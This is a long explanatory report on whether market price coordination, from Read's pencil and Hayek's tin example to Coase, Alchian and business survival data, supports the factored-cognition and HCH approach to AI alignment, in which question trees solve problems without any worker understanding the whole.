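# Market prices as coordination of dispersed knowledge without global understanding, and what they show about task decomposition

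## The argument from markets to task decomposition

Markets coordinate the work of millions of people through prices, though no participant understands the whole arrangement. Some people who think about artificial intelligence infer that many workers, human or machine, might also divide up a hard intellectual problem, each handling a small piece, without any of them understanding the whole solution.

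The standard illustration is Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958), which traces the people behind an ordinary yellow pencil. Loggers cut the cedar in Northern California and Oregon, using saws that depend on ore miners and steelmakers, and rope that depends on hemp growers. A mill in San Leandro, California, cuts the logs into slats less than a quarter of an inch thick, then dries, tints and waxes them. The "lead" is graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and clay from Mississippi, baked for hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. The eraser's active ingredient is a rubber-like product made from sulfur chloride and rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies. Read also counts the growers of the castor beans used in the lacquer, the lighthouse keepers who guided the graphite ships, and the men who poured the concrete for the dam that powers the mill.

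Read's best-known claim is that no single person knows how to make a pencil, not even the president of the pencil company. A less noticed claim, which matters more later in this report, is that hardly any of the people who help make pencils do so because they want one. They work to pay for other things, and some may never have seen a pencil. Read found no "master mind" directing the whole process, yet American factories made about one and a half billion pencils a year. The essay is a political tract, published by the Foundation for Economic Education, which Read had founded, and in it Read argues that governments should leave people free to produce. The argument about task decomposition relies only on the essay's facts about the pencil.

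No single participant in making the pencil has *global understanding*, which is a grasp of the whole problem and of how the partial solutions fit together. A graphite miner may still know a great deal about graphite. The economist Friedrich Hayek had already made the general point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he credited prices with putting to use knowledge that is "not given to anyone in its totality".

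### HCH and factored cognition

The AI side of the comparison starts from a thought experiment that Paul Christiano published in 2016. Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people actually want. In the thought experiment, a person named Hugh has to answer a question and may consult a machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this process *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

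The definition fits on one line. Write H(q, M) for the answer the person gives to question q with machine M at hand. Then HCH is the machine for which

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH) for every question q.

Nobody can build this as described, because it requires perfect imitation of a person and sets no limit on the number of copies. Christiano meant it as an ideal for real systems to approximate, and as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for.

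The research organisation Ought set out to learn whether thinking can be split up like this. The usual numerical example comes from its *Factored Cognition*, which starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. That person can then delegate up to 100 tasks to assistants, who are fast copies of the same person with 15 minutes each. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the first layer has 100 people, the second 10,000 and the third a million. The third layer alone provides 250,000 hours of thinking, or about 125 years of full-time work, though no one in it thinks for more than 15 minutes.

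*Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split in this way into small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker with little context. Ought says the workers "don't know the big picture". In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) turns the hypothesis into a research question by asking under what conditions a group can manage a complex cognitive task when each member has only minimal context. A *question tree* is any arrangement, such as HCH, in which workers split questions on the way down and combine answers on the way up.

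### A tree with three levels

Ought once had volunteers work on programming problems one after another, in ten-minute turns. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) gives a simple example of these problems, counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The same puzzle can show how a task splits into a tree of subproblems, and with 5 in place of 100, the whole tree is small enough to follow by hand.

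The worker at the top notices that every such sum has a largest number, which must be 4, 3, 2 or 1. If the largest number is 3, for instance, the remaining numbers must add up to 2, and none may exceed 3. The second level therefore gets four subquestions, one for each possible largest number.

| Largest number in the sum | Subquestion for the second level | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | In how many ways can numbers no larger than 4 add up to 1? | 1 |
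| 3 | In how many ways can numbers no larger than 3 add up to 2? | 2 |
| 2 | In how many ways can numbers no larger than 2 add up to 3? | 2 |
| 1 | In how many ways can numbers no larger than 1 add up to 4? | 1 |

The worker who receives the subquestion about adding up to 3 can split it the same way. Either the largest number is 2, which leaves 1 to make up, or it is 1, which leaves 2 to make up out of ones. Two workers on the third level get these questions, and each sends back the answer 1. The second-level worker adds them and reports 2. The worker at the top adds 1, 2, 2 and 1 and gets 6, which is correct. The six ways are 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1.

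For the original puzzle, the top worker needs 99 subquestions, just under Ought's limit of 100. The tree is dozens of levels deep and the answer is 190,569,291, but every worker still only lists the possible largest numbers and adds up the answers that come back.

The workers on the third level don't know that the puzzle concerns the number 5. Goldhaber and Evans call sub-tasks like theirs "self-contained", meaning that somebody can solve them without knowing the broader context. In their example, a hard physics problem is split into sub-tasks for people who need not know that physics is involved. They point out that this is unlike most real teamwork, where everybody knows what the team is trying to solve.

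### Why alignment researchers want such trees

One person could take apart the number 5 faster without a tree, but the tree makes each step small enough for a person to do, or to check after somebody else has done it. Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition* primer contrasts two ways of building AI systems. Developers can optimise a system from end to end and supervise only its final results, or they can build it out of steps that people understand and supervise the steps. Supervising results works as long as somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. That gets difficult when a question is beyond any human expert, but a checker might still be able to tell whether a single small inference is sound.

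There is also a practical reason, which is that a model needs examples to learn to think in a way people approve of. The only concrete method Ought knew of was to record people deliberating in explicit steps with narrow context, and then train a model to imitate the steps. Copies of the model can then fill the places in the tree. This is a central part of Christiano's plan for alignment, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, which alternates between amplification and distillation. Amplification combines several copies of a model into a small tree that can do more than a single copy can. Distillation trains a new, faster model to reproduce the tree's answers, and the new model is then used in the next tree.

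The need for data also explains why the workers get so little time. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and critic of the plan, describes a version in which each simulated person works for a single day. By his account, nobody could collect enough examples if each one took a month.

A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's post warns that if splitting up the work reduces ability too much, developers will have strong incentives to build their systems some other way, and those systems may not be aligned. The case for question trees therefore depends on the claim that small pieces of thinking can be combined without losing too much ability.

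### What the sceptic asks for

In the number puzzle, the insight came at the top of the question tree. Whoever saw that sorting the sums by their largest number counts every sum exactly once already understood how the pieces would fit together, and the remaining work was clerical. The sceptic about question trees says that all hard problems are like this. Somebody at or near the top must understand the problem well enough to split it and recombine the answers. Otherwise, the final answer can be wrong even if the answer to every subquestion is correct.

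Ought (2020) found a failure of recombination in an experiment with film reviews. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, then backed the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotes from the text, forming a three-level tree. Other participants each judged one step without seeing the rest. The judge of the top step had to assume that all the subclaims were true and say how likely this made the main claim.

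In one tree, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's political statements about Chinese history, stressed its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was in fact pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading. The judges missed this gap. The expert who split up the problem had read the entire review, and only the checkers were working without that context.

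A full question tree goes further, because the people who split the questions also have little context. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who understands no Chinese but follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Yudkowsky doubts that many small workers with no view of the whole can together form a powerful understanding. Christiano replies in the same document that the dispute stems from different views of how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He hopes experiments on simple tasks will resolve it.

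### The argument, premise by premise

This is where the pencil comes in. The sceptic holds that hard problems need somebody with global understanding, and the pencil looks like a counterexample that anyone can buy in a shop. Goldhaber and Evans make the connection themselves, though lightly. They call task decomposition "fundamental to modern economies" and give the example of an electric car, a job that people break into building an engine and battery, designing the steering and testing for safety, and then into smaller jobs still, until it reaches individuals who may have only a limited idea of how their work relates to the car. They treat it as an open question whether thinking can be divided in the same way. The argument from markets is bolder:

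1. Markets solve hard problems, such as getting pencils made out of materials and skills from all over the world.
2. No participant in a market has global understanding of the solution.
3. So it is possible to decompose a hard problem, and to fit the partial solutions together, without global understanding in any participant.
4. So a question tree may be able to solve hard problems even if nobody in it, the person at the top included, has global understanding.

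Statement 3 is only that decomposition doesn't *always* need global understanding, so one genuine case is enough to establish it. It leaves open how common such cases are and which problems they cover. Statement 4 is also hedged with "may". Anyone relying on a question tree for something important would need a stronger version of the argument and extra premises to support it.

Later evidence bears on the argument in two places, one of which is the word "solve" in premise 1. In a question tree, the person at the top wants an answer to a question and can ask whether the result answers it. Nobody posed the pencil problem to the market, and, as Read insisted, the logger and the miner aren't trying to solve it. Hayek spoke of undesigned systems that "solve problems which we should not be able to solve consciously", but a solution has to meet some standard, and there is more than one. If the standard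 is only that pencils get made and people buy them, premise 1 is hard to deny, but it has little to do with getting a correct answer to a question somebody asked. A stricter standard is that the cedar, the graphite and everyone's working hours go to the best available use, all things considered. That is much closer to what a question tree has to achieve, but the fact that pencils are made and sold doesn't show that the market meets it.

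The other place is the move from statement 3 to statement 4, which applies a result about prices to questions and answers. People in a market can do without global understanding because prices guide them. A pencil maker deciding whether to use less graphite can look at its price. A logger who cuts more cedar than people want will see the price fall and can cut less next month. A worker in HCH has a question from above and answers from below, all in words, and the job ends once the worker replies. Statement 4 depends on the assumption that these questions and answers can guide workers the way prices guide people in a market.

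The electric car shows how easy it is to confuse the two arrangements. The carmaker buys its steel at market prices, and nobody at the company needs to understand steelmaking. But somebody at the company decided that the car would have a battery and a steering system of a certain kind, and assigned the work on each to other people.

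## The socialist calculation debate and Hayek's account of prices, 1920–1945

A carmaker that needs steel can look up its price. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how managers would decide anything if the state owned every mine and steelworks, so that steel was never sold and had no price. His question opened the socialist calculation debate, a long argument among economists that led to Hayek's essay on knowledge. Both sides had to explain what prices do for people who don't understand the economy they work in.

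### Mises and the railway

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, expected a socialist state to have some prices. Its citizens would get coupons for consumer goods and could swap them. If one cigar regularly traded for five cigarettes, the officials handing out tobacco would have to respect that rate. But the state would own all the *capital goods*, the things people use to make other things, such as ore, machines and factories. Nobody would buy or sell these, so they would have no prices.

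Suppose officials are considering a new railway line. It will make some transport cheaper, but building it will take labour, iron, coal and machines. With market prices, they can compare the costs and savings in money. Without them, the officials are "groping in the dark", as Mises put it, because they have tonnes of one thing and hours of another and no way to subtract one from the other. They may have excellent engineers and know exactly what the citizens want, but they can't find out what else people could have made with the iron, or how much that would have been worth.

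Some socialists wanted to count in hours of labour instead. Mises answered by comparing two products. One takes eight hours of work plus two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The other takes nine hours plus one unit of the material. Both count as ten hours of labour, though the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

Mises made two exceptions. An economy in which nothing ever changed could go on repeating its old decisions. A farmer living in isolation, or the head of a household that makes what it uses, can follow every process from start to finish and judge directly what is worth doing. In his account, prices substitute for this understanding of the whole once an economy is too large for one person to follow.

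### Lange, Lerner and prices without owners

The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought the problem so important that he proposed a statue of Mises for the great hall of the future planning board, but he rejected Mises's conclusion. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, argued that a socialist economy could have prices for capital goods without private owners. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, trace his reply to a distinction between two meanings of "price". A price can be what people pay in a market or, more generally, the terms on which one alternative is available in place of another. Lange held that planners need only prices in this second sense, which a board can announce.

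The board starts with arbitrary prices. The managers of state enterprises must treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand production until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. Consumers and workers choose freely. The board then raises the price of whatever ran short and lowers the price of whatever piled up, and repeats this *price adjustment* until supply meets demand.

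For example, the board might post a steel price of 10. Factories order 120 tonnes and the steelworks offer only 100, so the board raises the price to 11.50. Orders fall to 105 tonnes and the steelworks now offer 115, so the board lowers the price to 11, where both figures are 110. The board can find this price without knowing how to make steel or what the factories want it for.

Abba Lerner, another economist on the socialist side, discussed an even shorter instruction, which was to tell managers to maximise their own enterprise's profits. In *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1937) pointed out that these managers will expand production until the revenue from one more unit just covers its cost, and that this moves the economy towards an equilibrium. The equilibrium is not necessarily a good one, because an enterprise large enough to influence its own price can profit by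 producing too little. This is one reason for Lange's rule that managers take the posted price as fixed.

Lange's scheme keeps the feedback from prices but drops private ownership. It is encouraging for the argument from markets, at least on paper, because Lange's economy is deliberately designed, unlike the one that makes Read's pencils, and yet the board at the top has no global understanding. The board's job still differs from that of the person at the top of a question tree, because it sets prices and watches for shortages but never splits a problem into parts.

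In a 1990 introduction to the essay by Mises, the economist Jacek Kochanowicz recalls that Hayek asked what would motivate Lange's managers and whether anything would stop them cheating. Hayek also doubted that a board could correct prices as fast as conditions change. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour socialist planning, raise another problem. In the steel example, at a price of 10, the factories want 20 tonnes more than there is. In a market, the steel goes to whoever will pay most. Lange's scheme has no such rule, and a factory that goes without may be unable to supply its customers, who then can't supply theirs.

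Lange promised a reply to Hayek in 1940, but it didn't appear until 1967. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that by 1945 Lange found his study too far from his current views to be worth revising. In the 1967 reply, Lange conceded that he had assumed his trial-and-error method would settle on the right prices. He argued that this hardly mattered any more, since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, though he allowed that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

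### Knowledge that nobody holds whole

In his 1945 essay, Hayek explains why nobody has all the data a computer would need to allocate resources. He grants that a person with all the facts could work out the best use of every resource by logic alone. But the facts are *dispersed knowledge*, held in pieces by many people and never collected. He stresses knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing of a machine that stands idle part of the week or a surplus stock that could bridge an interruption in supplies. A shipper makes a living from knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty.

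These people could send reports to a planning board. But to turn the reports into statistics, officials would have to group things that differ in quality or location, and a decision may depend on those differences. The facts also change from day to day, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in. Hayek therefore wants to leave the decision to the person on the spot. That person knows about the idle machine, but not what the rest of the economy needs from it.

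Hayek answers that the person on the spot needs to know very little about the rest of the economy, only how much harder or easier it has become to get each thing relative to other things. He thinks that even a single mind with all the facts would work this way. It could not rethink the whole economy after every small change, so it would give each resource a number for its importance and compare the numbers. In a market, prices serve as these numbers.

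### Following the tin

Hayek's example starts when tin becomes scarce somewhere in the world, either because a source of supply has disappeared or because somebody has found a new use for tin. He deliberately doesn't say which, because he thinks the cause makes no difference to the people who use tin. The version below adds a closed mine and some invented companies.

| What happens | What the people involved know | What they can't learn from the price |
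|---|---|---|
| A mine closes. | The owner and the regular buyers know about it directly. | No price has changed yet. |
| The buyers turn to other mines and offer more for tin. | The other mines know that their orders have gone up. | Whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. |
| A canning company on another continent has to pay more for tin. | The canner knows how much tin a can takes, what glass jars would cost and which customers would accept them. | How long tin will stay expensive, and who needs it more urgently. |
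| The canner puts some of its fruit in jars. | A glassmaker knows that orders are up and which furnaces have room. | Why people suddenly want more jars. |
| Glass becomes more expensive, and a brewer changes from bottles to aluminium cans. | The brewer knows what bottles and cans cost and what its drinkers will put up with. | That tin had anything to do with it. |

Hayek makes two claims about the result. The modest one is that tens of thousands of people start to use tin more sparingly without being ordered to, so "they move in the right direction". The stronger one is that the market arrives at the solution a single mind with all the information might have reached. The tin example supports only the modest claim. It doesn't show that the canner saves the right amount of tin or that the most urgent users end up with it, and Hayek himself says that such adjustments are probably never perfect.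 He offers no model or measurements. If solving the problem means putting every resource to its best available use, Hayek asserts that markets come close to this but doesn't demonstrate it.

### What the canner doesn't know, and what it must know

The canner may not know why the price changed, who else is involved, or how tin is allocated overall.

Buyers who don't know why a price has risen can make expensive mistakes. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, point out that tin may have become more expensive because of a miners' strike, or because the world is running out of easily mined tin. In a strike, a canner should probably wait a few weeks, but if the tin is running out, it should buy machinery for filling jars. Today's price could be the same in both cases, and in their view the current price "is never enough in itself". Whether new machinery pays off depends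 on future prices, so the canner must either study how the tin price is determined, which takes far more knowledge than Hayek says tin users need, or assume that tomorrow's price will equal today's and often be wrong. The objection is especially awkward for Hayek because he insists that conditions change all the time.

Not knowing the other people does less harm. The canner knows its own suppliers and customers by name and doesn't need to know the brewer. Hayek remarks that months of investigation wouldn't identify everyone who responds to such a shortage.

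Global understanding would mean knowing where all the tin goes and whether any other arrangement would be better, and nobody in the example has it. A canner who telephones the mine and asks about the strike learns the cause but still knows almost nothing about the overall allocation. Cockshott and Cottrell's objection shows that market participants often need to know more than the price, but it does not refute the premise that none of them has global understanding.

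They also need to understand their own business. The canner has to know its costs, the possible substitutes for tin and what its customers will accept. If it is wrong about any of these, it will respond wrongly even to a perfectly informative price. Hayek treats this as demanding work, observing that managers with the same equipment can end up with very different costs and that keeping costs down takes constant effort. Because of prices, the canner doesn't have to understand mining or brewing, but it still needs to know a great deal about canning. A worker in HCH, with 15 minutes and a question from above, has much less knowledge to work with.

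### Do overlapping views make one market?

Hayek says that the whole acts as one market because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap". The canner sees both tin and glass, and the brewer sees both glass and aluminium. Traders connect places in the same way. If tin costs $20,000 a tonne in one city and $21,500 in another, and shipping costs $500, a trader who watches both cities can earn $1,000 a tonne by moving tin until the gap shrinks to about $500. If nobody watches both, the gap can persist.

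The chain can also break if a canner has never considered jars and keeps buying tin, because the glassmaker then never hears of the shortage. Hayek concedes that the price system works less well when prices are rigid. Prices also omit things nobody trades. In Mises's example, someone calculating whether a waterworks will pay can't include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through something like the loss of tourist traffic.

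Even an unbroken chain of overlap only spreads the news of a scarcity, and getting the amounts right takes repeated adjustment. If every canner in the world notices the rise in the price of tin and orders jars, together they might save three times as much tin as the closed mine used to supply. None of them can see this, because each sees only its own orders. The correction comes with the next price change, when tin gets cheaper, jars get more expensive and some canners switch back. Hayek's claim depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", and he gives no test for how much overlap is sufficient.

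The judges in Ought's film-review experiment also had overlapping views, since they worked with the same subclaims, but they had no signal comparable to a price that would change when the argument had a gap.

### A planning office is not one mind either

Hayek compares the market with a single mind that would have to know everything. Cockshott and Cottrell reply that socialists never proposed such a thing. A planning office divides the mental work among many officials, and most of its information is in ledgers and forms rather than in anyone's head. If this is right, planners also manage without global understanding, and a planning office resembles the question tree more than any market does, because instructions go down and reports come back up.

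The Soviet experience is a discouraging precedent. According to the economist Alec Nove, whose account Cottrell and Cockshott summarise, Soviet planners gave enterprises targets that were too general, and the goods one enterprise made didn't match what another needed. Managers had to make up for this with informal barter. An enterprise with only a broad target can't know exactly which product others will need, so parts that each meet their target may not fit together. Cottrell and Cockshott accept much of this but blame the lack of computing power, and think modern computers could produce a fully detailed plan.

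Cockshott and Cottrell also tried to count the messages that a market and a plan would need. In each round of their market model, every firm asks each of its suppliers for a price, receives a quote, sends an order and gets a dispatch note with the delivery. With *n* firms and *m* suppliers per firm, that makes 4*nm* messages a round. Under the plan, a central office sends out the orders, so nobody needs price requests or quotes. Each firm reports its production methods once, at the start, which takes about as much communication as one round of price requests and quotes. For 1,000 firms with 20 suppliers each, ten rounds take 800,000 messages in the market and the equivalent of 440,000 under the plan. Cockshott and Cottrell also expect the plan to need fewer rounds.

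These figures depend on assumptions that Hayek had already attacked. In the model, production methods stay the same, each firm knows its own methods and reports them correctly, and what consumers want doesn't depend on prices. The figures show that sending known facts to a central office can take few resources, but not that firms have those facts to send. Cockshott and Cottrell make a stronger point when they note that some of Hayek's examples are out of date. Airline booking computers, for instance, already collected the kind of knowledge about unused space that his shipper made a living from.

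They say little about incentives, which are central to the economist Samuel Bowles's assessment in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge*. Bowles considers the 1945 essay the best explanation of how self-interested people could produce a well-ordered economy. He thinks the explanation works because a price is both a message about scarcity and a motive for acting on it. When tin becomes more expensive, the canner learns that it is scarce and also starts losing money on every can. Lange's managers learn about scarcity from prices too, but their motive to act on it has to come from somewhere else. A subquestion in a question tree is likewise only a message, and HCH relies on every worker trying to give a good answer.

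Bowles thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that real markets work as Hayek describes, because the economy is dominated by monopolies and large organisations and is reaching the planet's limits. Since the 1980s, economists have built many models of what happens when one side of a deal knows something that the other doesn't. For example, a worker knows how hard she worked and her employer doesn't, so they can't write a contract that covers it, and no price makes up for the gap. In these models, the owners and managers of a company face the same information problems that Hayek expected to make central planning fail.

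## Firms, profit and loss, and repeated trial, 1937 onward

The canner in Hayek's example learns about tin from its price, but a manager, rather than a price, determines which workers in the cannery fill the cans and which seal them. Managers direct much of the work in a market economy in this way. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why managers exist at all if prices can coordinate production by themselves.

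### The cost of using prices

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase notes that in economic theory, workers move to wherever pay is higher until the difference disappears. Inside a firm, a worker changes departments because someone orders it. Coase borrows the economist D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

Either managers or prices can often coordinate the same work. A department store can assign floor space to its sections or make them bid for it. In the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could rent a workroom and power, get looms and yarn on credit, and so run a one-person business.

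Coase's answer is that using the market has costs, because people have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. If each of ten workers on a canning line sold the half-finished can to the next, they would have to agree on nine prices. Buyers also often don't know in advance what they will want. A canner can order next year's tin by weight and quality, but can't list everything it will need its workers to do. An employment contract avoids this problem by leaving the details open. The worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for a wage, and the employer decides the instructions later.

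This raises the opposite question of why one giant firm doesn't do everything. Coase thinks organising each additional transaction costs more as a firm grows, and that its managers increasingly fail to put resources where they are worth most. A firm therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction itself would cost as much as using the market or leaving it to another firm. He expects costs and mistakes to rise faster when a firm's activities are far apart, dissimilar, or exposed to changing prices. Eight years later, Hayek used much the same conditions to argue against central planning.

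If Coase is right, prices and managers together coordinate the making of a pencil, and it isn't clear how much of that coordination is due to prices. It can still be true that nobody in a market understands the whole. Coase quotes the economist Maurice Dobb, who describes a businessman planning consciously inside his own firm while remaining "mainly unconscious" of his role in the wider economy. But Coase's account does imply that people inside the firms that prices connect have a good deal of understanding.

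### The economy seen from Mars

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, thought that economists had badly underrated firms. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he imagines a visitor from Mars approaching Earth with a telescope that shows social structures. Firms appear as large green areas, connected by red lines that represent market transactions. The visitor would be surprised to hear people call this a market economy, since "organizational economy" fits better. The view would be much the same over the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people in both were employees.

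Simon limits the claim to developed economies. *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, cites International Labour Organization figures showing that about 60% of the world's workers have informal jobs, often working alone or with their families, and that the share is nearer 90% in low-income countries. Even in rich countries, most firms are very small. According to Eurostat's *Structural business statistics overview* (2025), the European Union had 33.1 million active enterprises in 2023, with an average of about five people each. The 0.2% that were large employed more than a third of the workforce.

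Simon also objected to economists explaining organisations only through ideas such as transaction costs, a tradition that grew out of Coase's essay, because these explanations leave out authority and the way employees come to identify with their organisation. Both help people coordinate without prices.

An employee who takes instructions from above and reports back somewhat resembles a worker in a question tree. But people who work for a carmaker know they are making cars, and the engineers who design the steering can walk over and ask about the battery. The goods a carmaker buys on the market are often much easier to describe, such as a quantity of steel of a certain grade. Markets are good evidence that large units, each with people who understand its product, can work together without anyone understanding the whole economy. They are much weaker evidence about dividing a single piece of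 thinking into 15-minute parts, because a market economy usually leaves managers to divide such work.

### Success without understanding

Managers may not know why their own methods work, either. Most economic models, as Blume and Easley (2007) describe them in *Market Competition and Selection*, assume that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. The American economist Armen Alchian tried to do without this assumption.

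Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argues that "maximise profits" is not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain. One plan may have a higher average profit but risk a large loss, while another has a lower average and less risk, and neither is "the maximum". Alchian therefore looks at which firms survive. Those that make a profit carry on and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. A surviving firm need not make the largest possible profit. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly.

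In his simplest example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They look well informed, but they were just lucky. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there start moving again, and the traffic pattern changes although no traveller has changed direction.

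In a second, more realistic example, wages rise and every owner tells an interviewer that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Some firms already happened to use fewer workers per machine. Their costs are now lower than their rivals', so they are more likely to survive, and eventually the average firm uses less labour. An economist could have predicted this from the wage rise, even though no firm responded to it.

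This goes further than Hayek's tin example, in which the canner at least understood canning and decided to use jars. Alchian doesn't believe real firms act at random, and he adds deliberate behaviour in the second half of the essay. Businesses copy what seems to have worked for others, such as a customary markup or a certain way of advertising, often without knowing which part mattered. Some copy badly and accidentally find something better, which others then copy. He compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

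Alchian's idea of selection among firms is encouraging for people who hope that a group can do well without anyone understanding the solution. But he notes that selection can only pick from methods that somebody has tried. If nobody has tried the best one, the surviving firms will be using something worse.

Alchian is equally doubtful that an individual firm can find the best method by trial and error. The firm would have to be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, and every step towards the best method would have to improve on the last. He describes a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always climbing, it can reach the top of its rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down. If conditions also keep changing, the firm can't compare this year's result with last year's, because something other than its method may have caused the difference. Then all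 it can learn from a trial is whether it survived. He concludes that the economy finds successful methods by having many firms try many things at once, rather than by individual firms converging on them through careful search.

A question tree could imitate part of this by giving the same question to many workers who approach it differently. It would still need a test that, like running out of petrol, stops the bad approaches without anyone having to understand them. Running a computer program may be enough to test it, but nobody has such a test for questions like whether an argument in moral philosophy is sound.

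### Competition as a way of finding things out

Hayek returned to the subject in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). In 1945 he had described how prices pass on facts that somebody already has. In the lecture he argued that nobody knows many of the relevant facts until people compete. Nobody would hold a race if they knew who was going to win, and for the same reason, having ten bakeries compete would be wasteful if everyone knew which could make the best bread most cheaply. Hayek objected that economists usually begin with a given supply of scarce goods, when people have to discover through competition which things are scarce, or even which things are goods.

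The discovery is painful because people base their plans on what they expect to sell, and many turn out to be wrong. Hayek says the market brings expectations into line with one another by disappointing them, and he calls this negative feedback. A baker who expected to sell 300 loaves but sells 180 bakes fewer the next day, or closes.

Hayek concedes in the lecture that a market doesn't in general ensure that people's more important needs are met before less important ones. An organisation, in his terms, uses its means for a single ranked set of purposes, whereas a market serves the separate and often conflicting purposes of everyone in it. He therefore compares markets with whatever people could achieve by any other available method, rather than with an ideal allocation, and by that standard he thinks they do very well. By Hayek's distinction, HCH is an organisation, since every worker in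 it is supposed to help answer the top-level question. He believed organisations are at a disadvantage because only their managers' knowledge can influence what they do.

Hayek also admits that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter. An observer would have to know all the facts that competition was supposed to discover, and then there would be no need for competition. He falls back on the broad claim that societies that rely on competition discover more than others, which he thinks the history of civilisation bears out. That may be true, but such societies differ from others in many other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference is due to prices.

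*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that people treat the fast pace of new products and falling costs as proof that free markets serve the common good, although nobody can predict the consequences of innovation and some may be harmful. A firm can profit from a discovery that harms somebody else.

### How many businesses survive

US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on establishments, which are single business locations, give an idea of how much trial and error there is. Of the private-sector establishments that opened in the year to March 2013, 79.6% were still open after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten. The rates for later openings are almost the same, at 77.9% after one year, 51.4% after five and 34.7% after ten, according to LendingTree's *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis of the bureau's data up to March 2025.

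Not all of these closures are failures of a firm, because the count includes single shops closed by a chain. Some European statistics follow whole enterprises instead. Spain's national statistics office, INE (2025), found that 41.9% of enterprises born in 2018 survived for five years. In Belgium, 63.5% of VAT-registered enterprises created in 2019 were still active at the end of 2024 (Statbel, *Survivals of VAT-registered enterprises*). The two offices may define births and deaths differently, so the gap between the countries is hard to interpret. Yanatma (2025) reports from Eurostat data that 3.5 million businesses opened in the European Union in 2023 and 2.8 million closed, out of about 33 million.

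The American closure rate falls with age. About 20% of the 2013 establishments closed in their first year, but only about 8% of those that had lasted nine years closed in their tenth. Chance alone can produce this pattern, even if the survivors learned nothing and were no better from the start. Alchian gives an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, who imagined two million Parisians pairing off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the player who won the first toss no longer has a lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. The game involves no skill, but most pairs finish early and the rest become ever less likely to stop, because a player who has lasted a long time usually has a large lead.

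Surviving businesses also grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows for 23 years a group that began with about 569,000 establishments and 4.1 million jobs. By March 2017 about 102,000 establishments were left, but they had 2.3 million jobs, more than half the original number. The average survivor had grown from 9.1 employees in 1995 to 22.7. Across the whole economy, job gains and losses are far larger than the net change in employment. In the last quarter of 2025, growing and newly opened establishments added 7.8 million jobs while shrinking and closing ones lost 7.2 million, according to the Bureau's *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026).

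These figures show that people in a market economy start many businesses, that most of these close, and that workers end up in the ones that last. They don't include productivity, so they can't show whether the businesses that closed were worse. A café with the best coffee on its street may have closed after eight months because of trouble with its landlord.

### What a firm can carry from one trial to the next

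Suppose the café opens with $50,000 of the owner's savings and loses $2,000 a month. At that rate it can stay open for 25 months. Each month she can change something, such as closing on Mondays, dropping the lunch menu or raising the price of a sandwich, and then compare the accounts with the month before. Her savings limit how many mistakes she can make before the money runs out, and because the money is hers, she has a strong reason to notice them.

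The café keeps what it has learned in its accounts, its recipes and its staff's knowledge of the neighbourhood. The accounts only partly meet Alchian's requirement that a firm be able to tell success from failure, because a bad month may be due to roadworks outside. The owner also builds up a reputation. Regular customers don't need to be persuaded again each morning, and a supplier she has always paid on time may wait a week for its money when business is slow. If she cheats either of them, she loses a reputation that took years to build.

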